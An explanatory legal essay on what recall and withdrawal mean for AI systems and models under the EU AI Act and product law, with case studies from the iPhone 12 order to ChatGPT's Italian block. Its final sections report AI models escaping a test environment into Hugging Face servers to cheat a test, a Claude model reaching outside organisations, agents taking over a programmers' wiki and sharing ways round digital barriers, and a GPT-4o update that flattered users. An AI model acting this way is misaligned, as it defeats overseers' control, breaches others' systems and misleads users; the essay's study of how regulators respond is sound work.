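# What recall and withdrawal mean for AI models and software in EU product law

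## Withdrawal and recall in EU product law and the AI Act

In European Union law, withdrawal and recall are the two main ways of getting a dangerous or unlawful product off the market. Withdrawal stops a product still in the supply chain from reaching anyone else. Recall covers products people already have, and traditionally means getting them back. Lawmakers wrote both measures with physical goods in mind. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024. It applies both measures to AI systems and to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products.

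AI systems and models are unusual things to recall. A system may run only on servers its provider controls, and it may change from week to week. Copies of a model may also be on computers whose owners nobody has on record. Whether an authority can act effectively against a harmful system or model depends first on what "recall" and "withdrawal" mean in law and who may order them. It also depends partly on the technology, and on timing, because much of the AI Act does not apply yet.

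### What the words mean for a kettle

The European Union's Regulation 2019/1020, under which national market surveillance authorities check most regulated goods, contains the basic definitions of withdrawal and recall. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a product still in the supply chain from being "made available on the market" (Article 3(23)). A recall is any measure "aimed at achieving the return of a product" that end users already have (Article 3(22)). For example, if the handle of an electric kettle comes loose when the water boils, an order to the importer and shops to stop selling the kettle is a withdrawal. That order doesn't cover kettles already sold to end users, such as families and hotels, and a measure to get those back is a recall.

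Both definitions depend on the aim of a measure, regardless of whether it succeeds. A measure aimed at getting kettles back from households is therefore a recall even if only one household in ten returns one.

Under Article 16, an authority must normally start by requiring the responsible business to correct the problem within a set period. The business may have to repair the product, stop supplying it, withdraw or recall it and alert the public, or destroy it or "otherwise" render it inoperable. It may also have to add warnings or meet conditions on further sale, but only if the product is dangerous in certain conditions or to certain people. If the business does nothing, or the risk persists, the authority itself must ensure that the product is withdrawn or recalled, or that its sale is restricted. If the risk is serious, Article 19 requires the product to be withdrawn or recalled where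 nothing else would work, or its supply to be banned. The business normally gets at least ten working days to put its case before any of these measures is taken, unless the matter is urgent.

That list includes rendering a product inoperable as a separate entry from recalling it. The European Commission's *Recall process from A to Z* (2021), a guide for businesses and authorities, likewise distinguishes recall from market withdrawal and other corrective actions. Whether disabling a product counts as a recall hardly matters for a kettle, but it matters for software because disabling it is usually the whole remedy.

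### From the 2021 draft to the final text

The European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021), the first draft of the AI Act, kept the definition of recall used for products like kettles almost unchanged. It defined recall as a measure aimed at "the return to the provider of an AI system made available to users". The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. This definition barely makes sense for software. A system that runs on the provider's servers is already with the provider, and a customer who holds a copy can send it back and still have it, so return achieves nothing unless the customer also deletes the remaining copy.

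The final definition, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, keeps return and adds "taking out of service or disabling the use" of the system, so a recall no longer requires the system to be returned. Taking out of service reverses "putting into service", the Act's term for supplying a system for first use directly to a customer or for the provider's own use. A hospital that stops running a triage system has taken it out of service, even if the software is still on its disks. The provider can often disable the use of a system remotely by revoking a licence key or closing an account.

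The final text also replaces the draft's "users" with "deployers". This is mostly a change of name, since both definitions exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity.

The definition of withdrawal changed in the opposite direction, back towards ordinary product law. In the European Commission's draft, withdrawal meant preventing the "distribution, display and offer" of an AI system. The final Article 3(17) uses the usual product-law definition, which is preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Because it omits display and offer, taking down an advertisement is no longer a withdrawal in itself. Making available is defined as supply "for distribution or use" in the course of business, whether paid or free. A provider that lets customers use a system without giving them a copy is therefore supplying it for use, whereas it was doubtful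 whether the draft's "distribution" covered that.

### Three problems in the wording

Article 3 defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask providers to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", but no article defines the recall or withdrawal of a model. Article 3's definitions of placing on the market and making available cover both systems and models, so the drafters did consider models when they wrote that article.

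The obvious fix is to read "model" where the definitions say "system". That works well enough for withdrawal. It works less well for recall, because that definition covers supply to deployers, and deployers use systems. The firms that take a model are often downstream providers, who build their own AI systems on it, so the definition's reference to deployers would have to change too. Even then, it is unclear whether recalling a model only obliges its provider to stop serving those firms or also means that the systems they built must stop running. A cautious Commission would rely on the words about restricting the making available of the model, which apply as written. Lawmakers could have closed the gap in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. They rewrote the definition of a safety component and added two definitions about company size,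 but did not change the definitions of recall and withdrawal.

The AI Act's definition of recall covers a system "made available to deployers", a term that excludes private users. A school that licenses a tutoring app is a deployer, but a parent who subscribes to the same app at home is not. Read literally, the definition does not allow the recall of an app that only families use. Regulation 2019/1020 does not have this gap because its end users include consumers.

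An authority could answer a provider who made this argument. If the provider has even one professional customer, it has made the system available to a deployer, and the definition does not limit the recall to that customer. If it has no such customer, the authority can instead order it to render the app inoperable, which Article 16 of the European Union's 2019 regulation allows whoever the users are. It is less certain that the authority could also rely on the 2019 regulation's wider definition of recall, because that regulation gives way to more specific legislation with the same objective. The literal reading also fits poorly with Article 79 of the AI Act, which requires authorities to pay particular attention to systems that put vulnerable groups at risk, because many people in those groups use AI at home.

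Article 20 requires the provider of a high-risk system that breaches the Act to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. The list names disabling separately, although the Act's definition of recall already includes it. The separate mention could cover a system that a firm built purely for its own staff, which the firm can disable but cannot recall because it has supplied the system to nobody. More likely, the word is simply repeated. The 2021 draft of this duty listed only repair, withdrawal and recall, and lawmakers seem to have addressed the same concern twice, once in the definition of recall and once in this list.

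Whether disabling counts as recall makes little difference to the provider. It could matter to authorities, because Article 79 mentions repair, withdrawal and recall but not disabling. A provider might argue that Article 20 lists disabling separately from recall, so the authority has no power to order it. The definition of recall is enough to rebut this argument, because it includes disabling.

### Who can act, and from when

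The AI Act reserves its heaviest requirements for high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Others are high-risk because they are products covered by the laws in Annex I, or safety components of such products, and the product needs an outside safety check. Under the European Union's July amendment, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the Annex I products. Most of the rest of the Act, including enforcement, has applied since 2 August 2026.

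| Who acts | Against what | What they can do | Usable in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (Article 20) | Its own high-risk system, if it has reason to think the system breaches the Act | Repair, withdraw, disable or recall | No. Starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| National authority (Article 79) | A system that presents a risk and breaches the Act | Order repair, withdrawal or recall; act itself if the operator does not | Yes, for banned practices and transparency duties. High-risk breaches wait |
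| National authority (Article 82) | A high-risk system that complies but still presents a risk | Order whatever measures remove the risk | No, for want of high-risk systems |
| AI Office (Article 75) | Systems whose provider also made the underlying model; systems in very large platforms and search engines | Use the powers of a national authority, including withdrawal and recall | Yes, within the same limits as Article 79 |
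| European Commission (Article 93) | General-purpose AI models | Ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall | Yes |

Article 79 is the main route for national authorities. In the text at ai-act-law.eu, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it against the whole Act. If it finds a breach, it must require the operator to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. The authority may set a deadline of up to 15 working days, or less where product law for that sector is stricter. The operator has the ordinary right to a hearing, so a case without urgency could take about five weeks from the first formal notice to the deadline, not counting the evaluation. Because 15 working days is little time to retrain a model but ample time to switch it off, a provider who cannot find a quick repair will probably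 disable the system, whichever of the three measures the authority intended.

If the operator does not act in time, the authority takes provisional measures on its national market and notifies the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, or 30 days for banned practices, the measures count as justified and the other authorities must take suitable restrictive measures of their own.

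Article 82 goes further because it covers even systems that have broken no rule. But it is limited to high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those that do not apply until 2027 and 2028. On the best reading, Article 82 already applies, but no systems fall under it yet.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Its new competence under the European Union's July amendment covers, for example, a chatbot from the same company that trained the model behind it. Exceptions include AI related to products under the Annex I laws, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The Office holds the powers in Articles 14(4) and 16(3) of Regulation 2019/1020, so it can order a provider to withdraw a system, recall it or render it inoperable. It must notify the competent national authority before it takes a system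 off that authority's market. It can back its orders with daily penalty payments capped at 5% of average daily income or turnover. It cannot give orders to an unrelated business that uses the chatbot, because deployers outside the provider's corporate group remain under national supervision. This limit hardly matters if the provider can cut off that business's access. If the business runs its own copy, taking the system out of service may require an order from a different authority.

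For AI models, the Commission acts alone, and Article 93 of the AI Act only lets it request a withdrawal or recall. The surrounding procedure determines what happens if a provider refuses.

So in December 2026 authorities have powers over AI systems but few rules to enforce. The most concrete case is a ban that took effect on 2 December. It covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose, or if the result is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A national authority can now order the provider of a "nudification" app to withdraw it. Recall is harder because most users of such an app are private individuals, and the definition of recall does not mention private use. An authority that wants to reach existing users would do well to order the provider to render the app inoperable,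 rather than rely on the word "recall" alone.

The later dates also leave many older systems outside the high-risk rules. Those rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider can also keep selling new units of an older type if the design is unchanged. Even if such a system is as faulty as a newer one, its provider may never have to recall it under Article 20. The bans apply regardless of a system's age.

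### Is AI a product?

An obvious argument for putting AI under product law is that the authorities already exist, with inspection powers, alert systems and long experience in deciding when a fault is serious enough to act on. The argument against is that this system was developed for physical, mechanical or chemical hazards in objects that someone can collect. An AI system can cause harm by breaching privacy or treating an applicant unfairly, and a laboratory test of a sample may not detect that.

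Ethicists who studied AI recalls in 2023, when the Act was still a draft, thought the fit was poor for these reasons. They also noted that if a provider closes a service to Europe, users there can still reach it through a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be somewhere else. This practical objection is weaker than it seems, because many recalled products, such as dangerous kettles, also stay in people's homes, and a measure that stops most use is still worth having.

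They proposed defining recall by its purpose. Any action that prevents harm by stopping people from using a faulty AI system, temporarily or permanently, would be a recall, and withdrawal would no longer be a separate measure. This is an improvement for systems on the provider's own servers, where shutting off access stops new and existing customers at once, so there is little point in separating withdrawal from recall. The definition also covers private users and clearly includes temporary suspension. The final AI Act moved considerably closer to this definition in its treatment of disabling.

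Merging withdrawal and recall hides whether existing users can still use a system, which is what an authority would most want to know. Two of the cases behind the proposal show this. In November 2022 Meta launched Galactica, a language model for scientists, and took it down after three days because it invented papers and references. That stopped everyone's use of the service. Midjourney, an image generator, suspended its free trials after people used it to make deceptive pictures of public figures, but kept the service running for paying customers. On the purpose-based view both are recalls. In the Act's terms, Midjourney restricted supply but recalled nothing from the people still using it.

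The older distinction also lets an authority choose withdrawal as the lighter measure. EU law requires it to act in proportion to the harm, and stopping new supply disrupts existing customers much less than switching off something they depend on. Where copies have left the provider's control, as with models whose weights anyone can download, taking down the download page prevents new copies but leaves all existing ones running. If withdrawal and recall were the same measure, a provider could take down the page and report a recall.

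## Systems that change after sale: the iPhone 12 order and an updated hiring tool

On 12 September 2023 the Agence nationale des fréquences (ANFR), the French agency that checks radio equipment, ordered Apple to stop sales of the iPhone 12 in France because the body could absorb too much radio energy from the phone. ANFR's *Temporary withdrawal from the market of the iPhone 12* (2023) reports a measurement of 5.74 watts per kilogram for a phone in the hand or a trouser pocket, where the limit is 4. The phone passed the separate test for carrying it in a jacket or bag. Apple also had to correct the phones already in use as soon as possible, or else recall them.

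The recall never happened. The iPhone 12 reduces its transmission power when it detects movement, because a moving phone is probably touching someone. Apple wrote an update that kept the phone in this low-power state permanently. ANFR tested the update and announced on 29 September that the phone now met the limit (ANFR, *Téléphone Apple iPhone 12*, 2023). Apple released the update in mainland France on 25 October. A version for the overseas departments followed, and ANFR lifted the sales ban on 15 December (ANFR, *IPhone 12 marketing can resume in France*, 2023).

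An update could replace a recall because Apple still controlled the software on phones it had already sold. Of the seven phone models that failed ANFR's radiation checks in 2023, five got an update and two were withdrawn and recalled. An update is much less trouble for owners than a recall, but it doesn't fix a phone that never installs it.

Apple limited the fix to phones on French networks because it considered the phone lawful and the French tests wrong. Ireland's regulator also objected to the French order, relying on Apple's test reports without testing the phone. In August 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1760* (2025) found the French withdrawal justified. Europalov, a Norwegian site about EU law, gives the Commission's reasons in *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsbeslutning (EU) 2025/1760* (2025). EU radio rules require corrective action throughout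 the Union, so a phone with the update installed was still non-compliant if the fix worked only in France. AFP's *Apple to lower iPhone 12 radio power across EU* (2025) reported that Apple then agreed to extend the fix to the whole EU while still disputing the tests. Phones elsewhere in the EU kept transmitting as before for the nearly two years between the French order and the Commission's decision.

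ANFR's order named a model of phone, but whether a phone was legal came to depend on its software and on where that software took effect. AI systems raise the same difficulty more often because their providers change them more often. Under the AI Act, an update can also turn a system into a legally new one.

### When an update makes a new system

The Act calls such an update a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), this is a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment (the check before supply that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements). The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

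Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, the system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the changed system should count as a new AI system, and gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of such a change.

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Since Article 3(23) already excludes planned changes of every kind, this exception mainly shows how much planning the Act requires. A statement that the provider will improve the model from time to time hardly specifies any changes in advance.

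The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding 2022 guide to EU product rules, has its own three-part test for software, which Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. An update creates a new product if it changes the original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, it also changes the hazard or raises the risk, and someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. Other updates and repairs can count as maintenance, as long as they do not affect compliance.

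The two tests differ over improvements. The Blue Guide's test is whether the risk has changed in kind or increased, whereas under the AI Act it is enough that compliance is "affected", which could include a change for the better. Recital 128 says the Act follows the established notion of substantial modification, which is a good reason to read Article 3(23) in light of the Blue Guide.

### Four changes to a hiring tool

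Schnurr wrote his paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. It is part of a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although the views are his own. He argues that routine updates should not normally trigger a new assessment, a position that would suit such companies.

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a high-risk AI system to screen job applications. The vendor had the system assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined competency profile. Schnurr describes four later changes but does not settle their status. Their likely status is as follows.

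- **Wider use.** The retailer starts using the tool for every job it advertises. This is still recruitment, but a tool assessed for shop assistants is now ranking accountants. If the vendor's documentation limits the tool to entry-level roles, the change probably alters its intended purpose. Schnurr thinks the threshold is unclear where the use stays within a single Annex III category, as it does here.
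- **Retraining.** The HR department retrains the model periodically on the last twelve months of applications, which may shift its performance across demographic groups. If the vendor planned this and set limits on those shifts, retraining within the limits is not substantial. Without a plan, a marked shift against one group probably is.
- **New scoring weights.** HR changes the weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using controls the vendor supplied. The vendor must have expected customers to use the controls, so this is probably not substantial as long as the settings stay within the range it assessed.
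- **A new underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, and accuracy changes significantly. This is the likeliest of the four to be substantial. A vendor could try to plan for it by fixing the tests that any replacement must pass, but it is uncertain whether that would be enough when nobody yet knows how the replacement behaves.

A broad first assessment therefore leaves the vendor room for more changes later, though it costs more at the start.

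### The authority tests version 1, but version 4 is on sale

Suppose a vendor sells a hiring tool like this across the EU in 2028, when the high-risk rules for recruitment apply. The vendor built the tool on another company's model, so a national authority supervises it.

| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 April | The vendor puts version 1 on the market |
| 5 June | The authority starts testing version 1 |
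| 19 June | Version 2 comes out, with retraining that the vendor had planned |
| 17 July | Version 3 comes out, with a new screen layout |
| 21 August | The authority finds that version 1 marks down older applicants, and gives the vendor ten working days to respond |
| 1 September | Version 4 comes out, with a new underlying model that the vendor had not planned for |
| 5 September | The authority orders the vendor to correct or withdraw the system by 26 September, 15 working days later |

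The Act has no rule on which versions such an order covers. Versions 2 and 3 involve no substantial modification, so they are the same system as version 1 and the order should cover them too. The vendor can still try to show that the retraining removed the fault.

Version 4 is a harder case because the vendor may argue that it is a new system the authority has never tested. But a new system needs a new conformity assessment, and skipping it is a breach that is easier to prove than age bias. A vendor who did carry out the assessment has a better argument. In the iPhone decision, the Commission cited a 2023 judgment that puts the burden of proving non-compliance on the member state, so the authority would probably have to test version 4 as well.

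The authority can avoid most of this argument by defining the order by the fault. The order could cover any present or future version that, when tested in a stated way, marks down older applicants. The Commission did something similar with the iPhone 12, which it found non-compliant when running without the software that keeps it in the low-power state. The order should also mention copies already installed. If customers run the tool on their own computers, versions 1, 2 and 3 may all still be in use, and replacing the version on sale leaves those copies unchanged.

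The repair may need a new conformity assessment. Read literally, Article 3(23) requires one, because the vendor did not plan the repair and its whole purpose is to affect compliance. But under the Blue Guide, a repair that only lowers the risk would not make the product new. Similarly, under the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, a security update is not a substantial modification if it reduces risk and does not change the product's intended purpose.

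Whether a repaired tool needs a new assessment should depend on the repair. Correcting a coding error, so that the tool works as the vendor originally assessed it, is maintenance. Retraining the whole model could introduce new faults, so the tool should be assessed again. The Blue Guide allows the vendor to reuse tests and documents for the parts that have not changed. For hiring tools, the vendor carries out the assessment itself under Article 43(2), so it does not have to wait for an outside body. But the firm that missed the fault then also approves the repair, so the authority would be wise to test the repair independently, as ANFR did.

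Apple took six weeks from the order to the release of its update, which only made an existing function permanent. With 15 working days, the hiring vendor would probably have to switch off the ranking feature while it worked on a repair.

### When the customer made the change

Under Article 25(1)(b), a customer who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider. In the fullest version of Schnurr's example, the retailer also uses the tool to assess its own staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. These changes probably make the retailer the provider, so the authority should address its order to the retailer.

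Under the July 2026 amendment, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the original vendor is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system", but it presumably remains responsible for the unmodified copies its other customers use. It must give the retailer the technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A vendor who refuses can face a fine. Vendors are exempt if they clearly specify that their system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, but that wording doesn't fit a hiring tool, which was high-risk from the start.

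The retailer can protect applicants by no longer using the tool, but it may need the vendor's help to repair a model that someone else built. The vendor may not know about the modification, since Schnurr finds no direct duty on the customer to report it.

### One faulty copy among twelve

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. Its provider has licensed it to twelve healthcare institutions in one country. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older patients, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce age bias and changes the explanations that doctors see. Data engineers at one hospital make further changes without the provider's oversight. Doctors there find that the explanations no longer help them talk to families, and many want a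 full reassessment, but the provider insists that it is still the same system.

If an authority finds a fault in this hospital's copy, it needs to know whether the finding applies to the copies at the other eleven institutions. Ferrario argues that the Act uses substantial modification to decide whether a system stays the same over time, but has no test of its own for whether two copies count as the same system at one moment. He proposes that they do if they have the same function, are subject to the same requirements for working properly, and meet them to the same degree.

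This test is too strict for recalls. Hospitals with different patients will rarely get identical performance, so a provider could point to a small difference in accuracy to keep copies with the same fault out of the order. A better test would be whether the copies share the cause of the fault. Article 79(4) supports this approach, because it requires an operator to take corrective action on all the systems concerned that it has supplied in the EU. All twelve copies need correcting if the fault is in a retrained model the provider sent to everyone, but only one does if the hospital's engineers caused it. In that case, the hospital may have become the provider of its copy.

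The authority can tell these cases apart only if someone has recorded what each site installed. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) points out that copies of the same system can diverge because of local data, update schedules and technical choices. The authority could start by making the provider list the version at each site, and then run the same test cases on all twelve.

### Older systems that change

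Older high-risk systems are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly (Future of Life Institute, *Article 111*). According to the recital reproduced by SpringLex (2024), a significant change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 is therefore exempt at first, but it will probably come under the rules if the vendor replaces its underlying model in 2028.

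The concept of substantial modification is hard to apply to these older systems because it depends on what the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment, and a system from before the rules never had one under the AI Act. The provider therefore has no approved plan to rely on, and even routine retraining might count as a significant change. That gives providers a reason to avoid changing old systems, including those that need improving. The 2030 deadline limits the problem only in the public sector.

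The freedom to keep selling unchanged units does not extend to physical products such as electronics, as Law360's *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (2025) noted when the Commission proposed the amendment.

### Does the concept suit software?

Bitkom, a German association of digital companies, thinks it does not. Bitkom's *The Future of the New Legislative Framework* (2026) argues that firms may need to update software several times a day, often with significant changes, and cannot carry out a conformity assessment each time. Bitkom would prefer an initial assessment of the product combined with a check on the firm's development process. The resulting certificate would cover later versions and need renewing about every three years.

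The objection is overstated for the AI Act. A change is not a substantial modification if it was planned or if it affects neither compliance nor intended purpose, and most daily updates should meet one of these conditions. The US medical regulator, the FDA, already has a framework in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to an AI device and how it will control them. The Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification in much the same way as the AI Act, and the Commission has drafted guidance on applying it to software. According to Schnurr, the criteria in the draft are whether an update opens new ways to attack a product, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The draft also gives examples of updates that are substantial modifications and updates that are not. Its criteria cover only cybersecurity, but the Commission could use the same method for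 AI.

Bitkom's proposal might even help an authority in one respect, because a vendor relying on version 1's certificate could hardly claim that version 4 was a different system.

Neither approach deals well with gradual change. A long series of small updates can produce a very different system even if no single update is substantial, and this might go unnoticed for too long under a three-year certificate. Schnurr suggests periodically checking the combined effect of the updates. That requires records, which may not exist for AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks using other software). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

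The new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, relies more on who controls the product. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. A patient injured after a faulty update to a triage system could benefit from this rule. A rejected job applicant probably could not, because the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination as such. The directive also gives authorities no power to order a recall, although considering who can still update the product would help them decide whom to order.

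The Commission must also issue guidelines on substantial modification, but its *Article 96* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, gives no deadline. In June, Schnurr described the guidelines as still forthcoming.

Broader changes may come through the European Product Act, a set of planned reviews of EU product law, including Regulation 2019/1020 and the New Legislative Framework, the common template for EU product laws. In *European product act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Ashton expected the Commission's proposals around September 2026. He noted that the framework focuses on when a product first goes on the market, while repair and recycling may require later compliance checks. Software updates may require them too. But Parliament and the member states would have to agree on any new law, so the first recalls of high-risk AI systems may well take place under current law.

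## Models used over the internet: ChatGPT in Italy and the Commission's powers over OpenAI

People who use a hosted model type a question into a browser, or their software sends one through an API (a programming interface), and the provider's servers return an answer. Unlike Apple's customers, who had phones, or a hiring tool's customers, who may have copies on their own computers, these users have neither a device from the provider nor a copy of the model.

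### When a hosted model reaches the market

EU product law applies to each individual unit. According to the Commission's Blue Guide, a kettle placed on the market after a new safety rule takes effect must meet that rule, even if shops have sold the same type for years. Placing a product on the market also involves, according to the guide, an offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in the product.

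A hosted model has no units in this sense. Counting every customer account as a unit would give a different starting date for the rules than counting every version. The date matters because providers have until 2 August 2027 to make general-purpose models comply if they were on the market before 2 August 2025. If each new account were a new unit, a model from 2024 would lose this extra time with its first new customer after the cut-off. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) advises providers to document which of their models are already subject to the rules.

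The AI Act avoids this because its rules apply to the model as a whole. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a system or model, and Article 3(10) counts supply for use as making available. Recital 97 lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market, alongside downloads and physical copies. A provider that builds its own model into its own product and sells that product has also placed the model on the market. OpenAI therefore places a model on the market when it first offers the model to people in the EU through ChatGPT, even if it sells no API access.

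The Commission's non-binding July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models add cloud services, web chatbots and phone apps to the list. They also treat everything the provider does to a model after its large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) starts as part of the same model's life. On that reading, a request to withdraw a model would cover all its updates, even renamed ones. A model from a new pre-training run would be a different model, even if customers reach it through the same app.

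### Models that only the company uses

Under recital 97, the duties for models do not apply to a provider's own model if the provider uses it for purely internal processes. Those processes must not be essential to supplying a product or service to others, and they must not affect people's rights. An insurer that trains a model and uses it to decide claims would not qualify, because those decisions affect people's rights. If an AI company uses an unreleased model to write code for its commercial products, it is harder to say whether that use is essential to supplying them. The products could probably run without the model, but writing their code may be a regular part of supplying them.

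Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption became important in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that they did so to cheat on the test. Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

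*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts such tests out of the Act's reach. The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

The lawyers' reading is better for a model that never goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and the duties on systemic risk apply only to providers of general-purpose models. But the exemption in Article 2(8) ends when the model goes on the market. Stan describes Sol, one of the two OpenAI models, as the company's flagship. If Sol was already available in the EU, the exemption doesn't cover later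 tests of it. The Commission also has a good argument about models that reach the market after an incident, because a provider can hardly assess a model's risks properly while ignoring what it did in testing.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, withdrawal is the wrong remedy for an unreleased model, because the provider isn't supplying it to anyone.

### Italy, March 2023

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training. It also found that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking visitors with Italian internet addresses and refunding people in Italy who had bought a subscription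 that month.

The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), not product law, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. Its order concerned the processing of data, and OpenAI chose to comply by blocking access to ChatGPT in Italy.

OpenAI's block nevertheless had the effect of both a withdrawal and a recall, because it shut out new and existing customers at the same time. Nobody had to return anything or install an update.

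The suspension of ChatGPT in Italy did not stop every app built on the same models. Within days, an Italian developer launched PizzaGPT, a simple chatbot that ran on OpenAI's API and worked in Italy. An authority that wants to stop a model, and not just one app, has to specify that in its order.

On 11 April the Garante set out the conditions OpenAI had to meet for the order to be lifted, and on 28 April ChatGPT returned to Italy. OpenAI had added a fuller privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age confirmation step for users. These changes addressed the data protection complaints without requiring a different model, but they would not have addressed a complaint that the model itself was dangerous.

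In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the block affected programmers. They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They then compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

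They also looked for signs that people were getting round the block by comparing Italy with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other places that estimates what would have happened in Italy without the block. Data on daily Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, suggested a significant rise in the use of circumvention tools.

The 50% figure is hard to accept as the effect of losing one chatbot, because ChatGPT was four months old and the average includes programmers who had never used it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky, uses daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. It found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

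The evidence on circumvention matters more for recalls, because it suggests that a block by location loses some of its effect within days among the users who most want the service. But searches and Tor traffic don't show how many people got around the block, and most casual users may have waited for the service to return.

### Taking back one version: GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI removed a faulty version of a model and kept the service running. On 24 and 25 April it had released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests and a small user trial had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

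Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to do anything, and most could carry on as before.

The rollback of the GPT-4o update removed one version everywhere, unlike the Italian block, which had removed every version of ChatGPT from one country. In the AI Act's terms, the rollback is best described as a corrective action. If the updated GPT-4o was the same model as its predecessor, as the Commission's guidelines imply, OpenAI repaired the model rather than withdrawing it.

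An authority could also ask for a rollback, which would often be better than a full withdrawal. The authority would need to name the faulty version and require the provider to keep an earlier one ready. But a rollback only helps if the earlier version doesn't have the fault, so it wouldn't work for a model that has been able to break into computer networks since its first release. OpenAI also acted faster than an authority could have. The whole episode took less than a week, and a provider normally gets at least ten working days just to respond to a planned measure.

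### What the Commission said in September 2026

In early September, researchers revealed that thousands of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki for programmers in May. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) reported that the agents left about 18,000 messages there, swapping answers to test questions and tricks for bypassing digital barriers. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI.

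On 11 September journalists asked Regnier about further attacks by the agents. He replied that it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order and keep their advanced models under control, according to an AFP report in El Financiero, *Incidentes de OpenAI levantan alertas en la Comisión Europea*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a fuller account of the AFP quotations. In extreme cases, Regnier said, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models." The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although it would have to determine that before withdrawing any of them.

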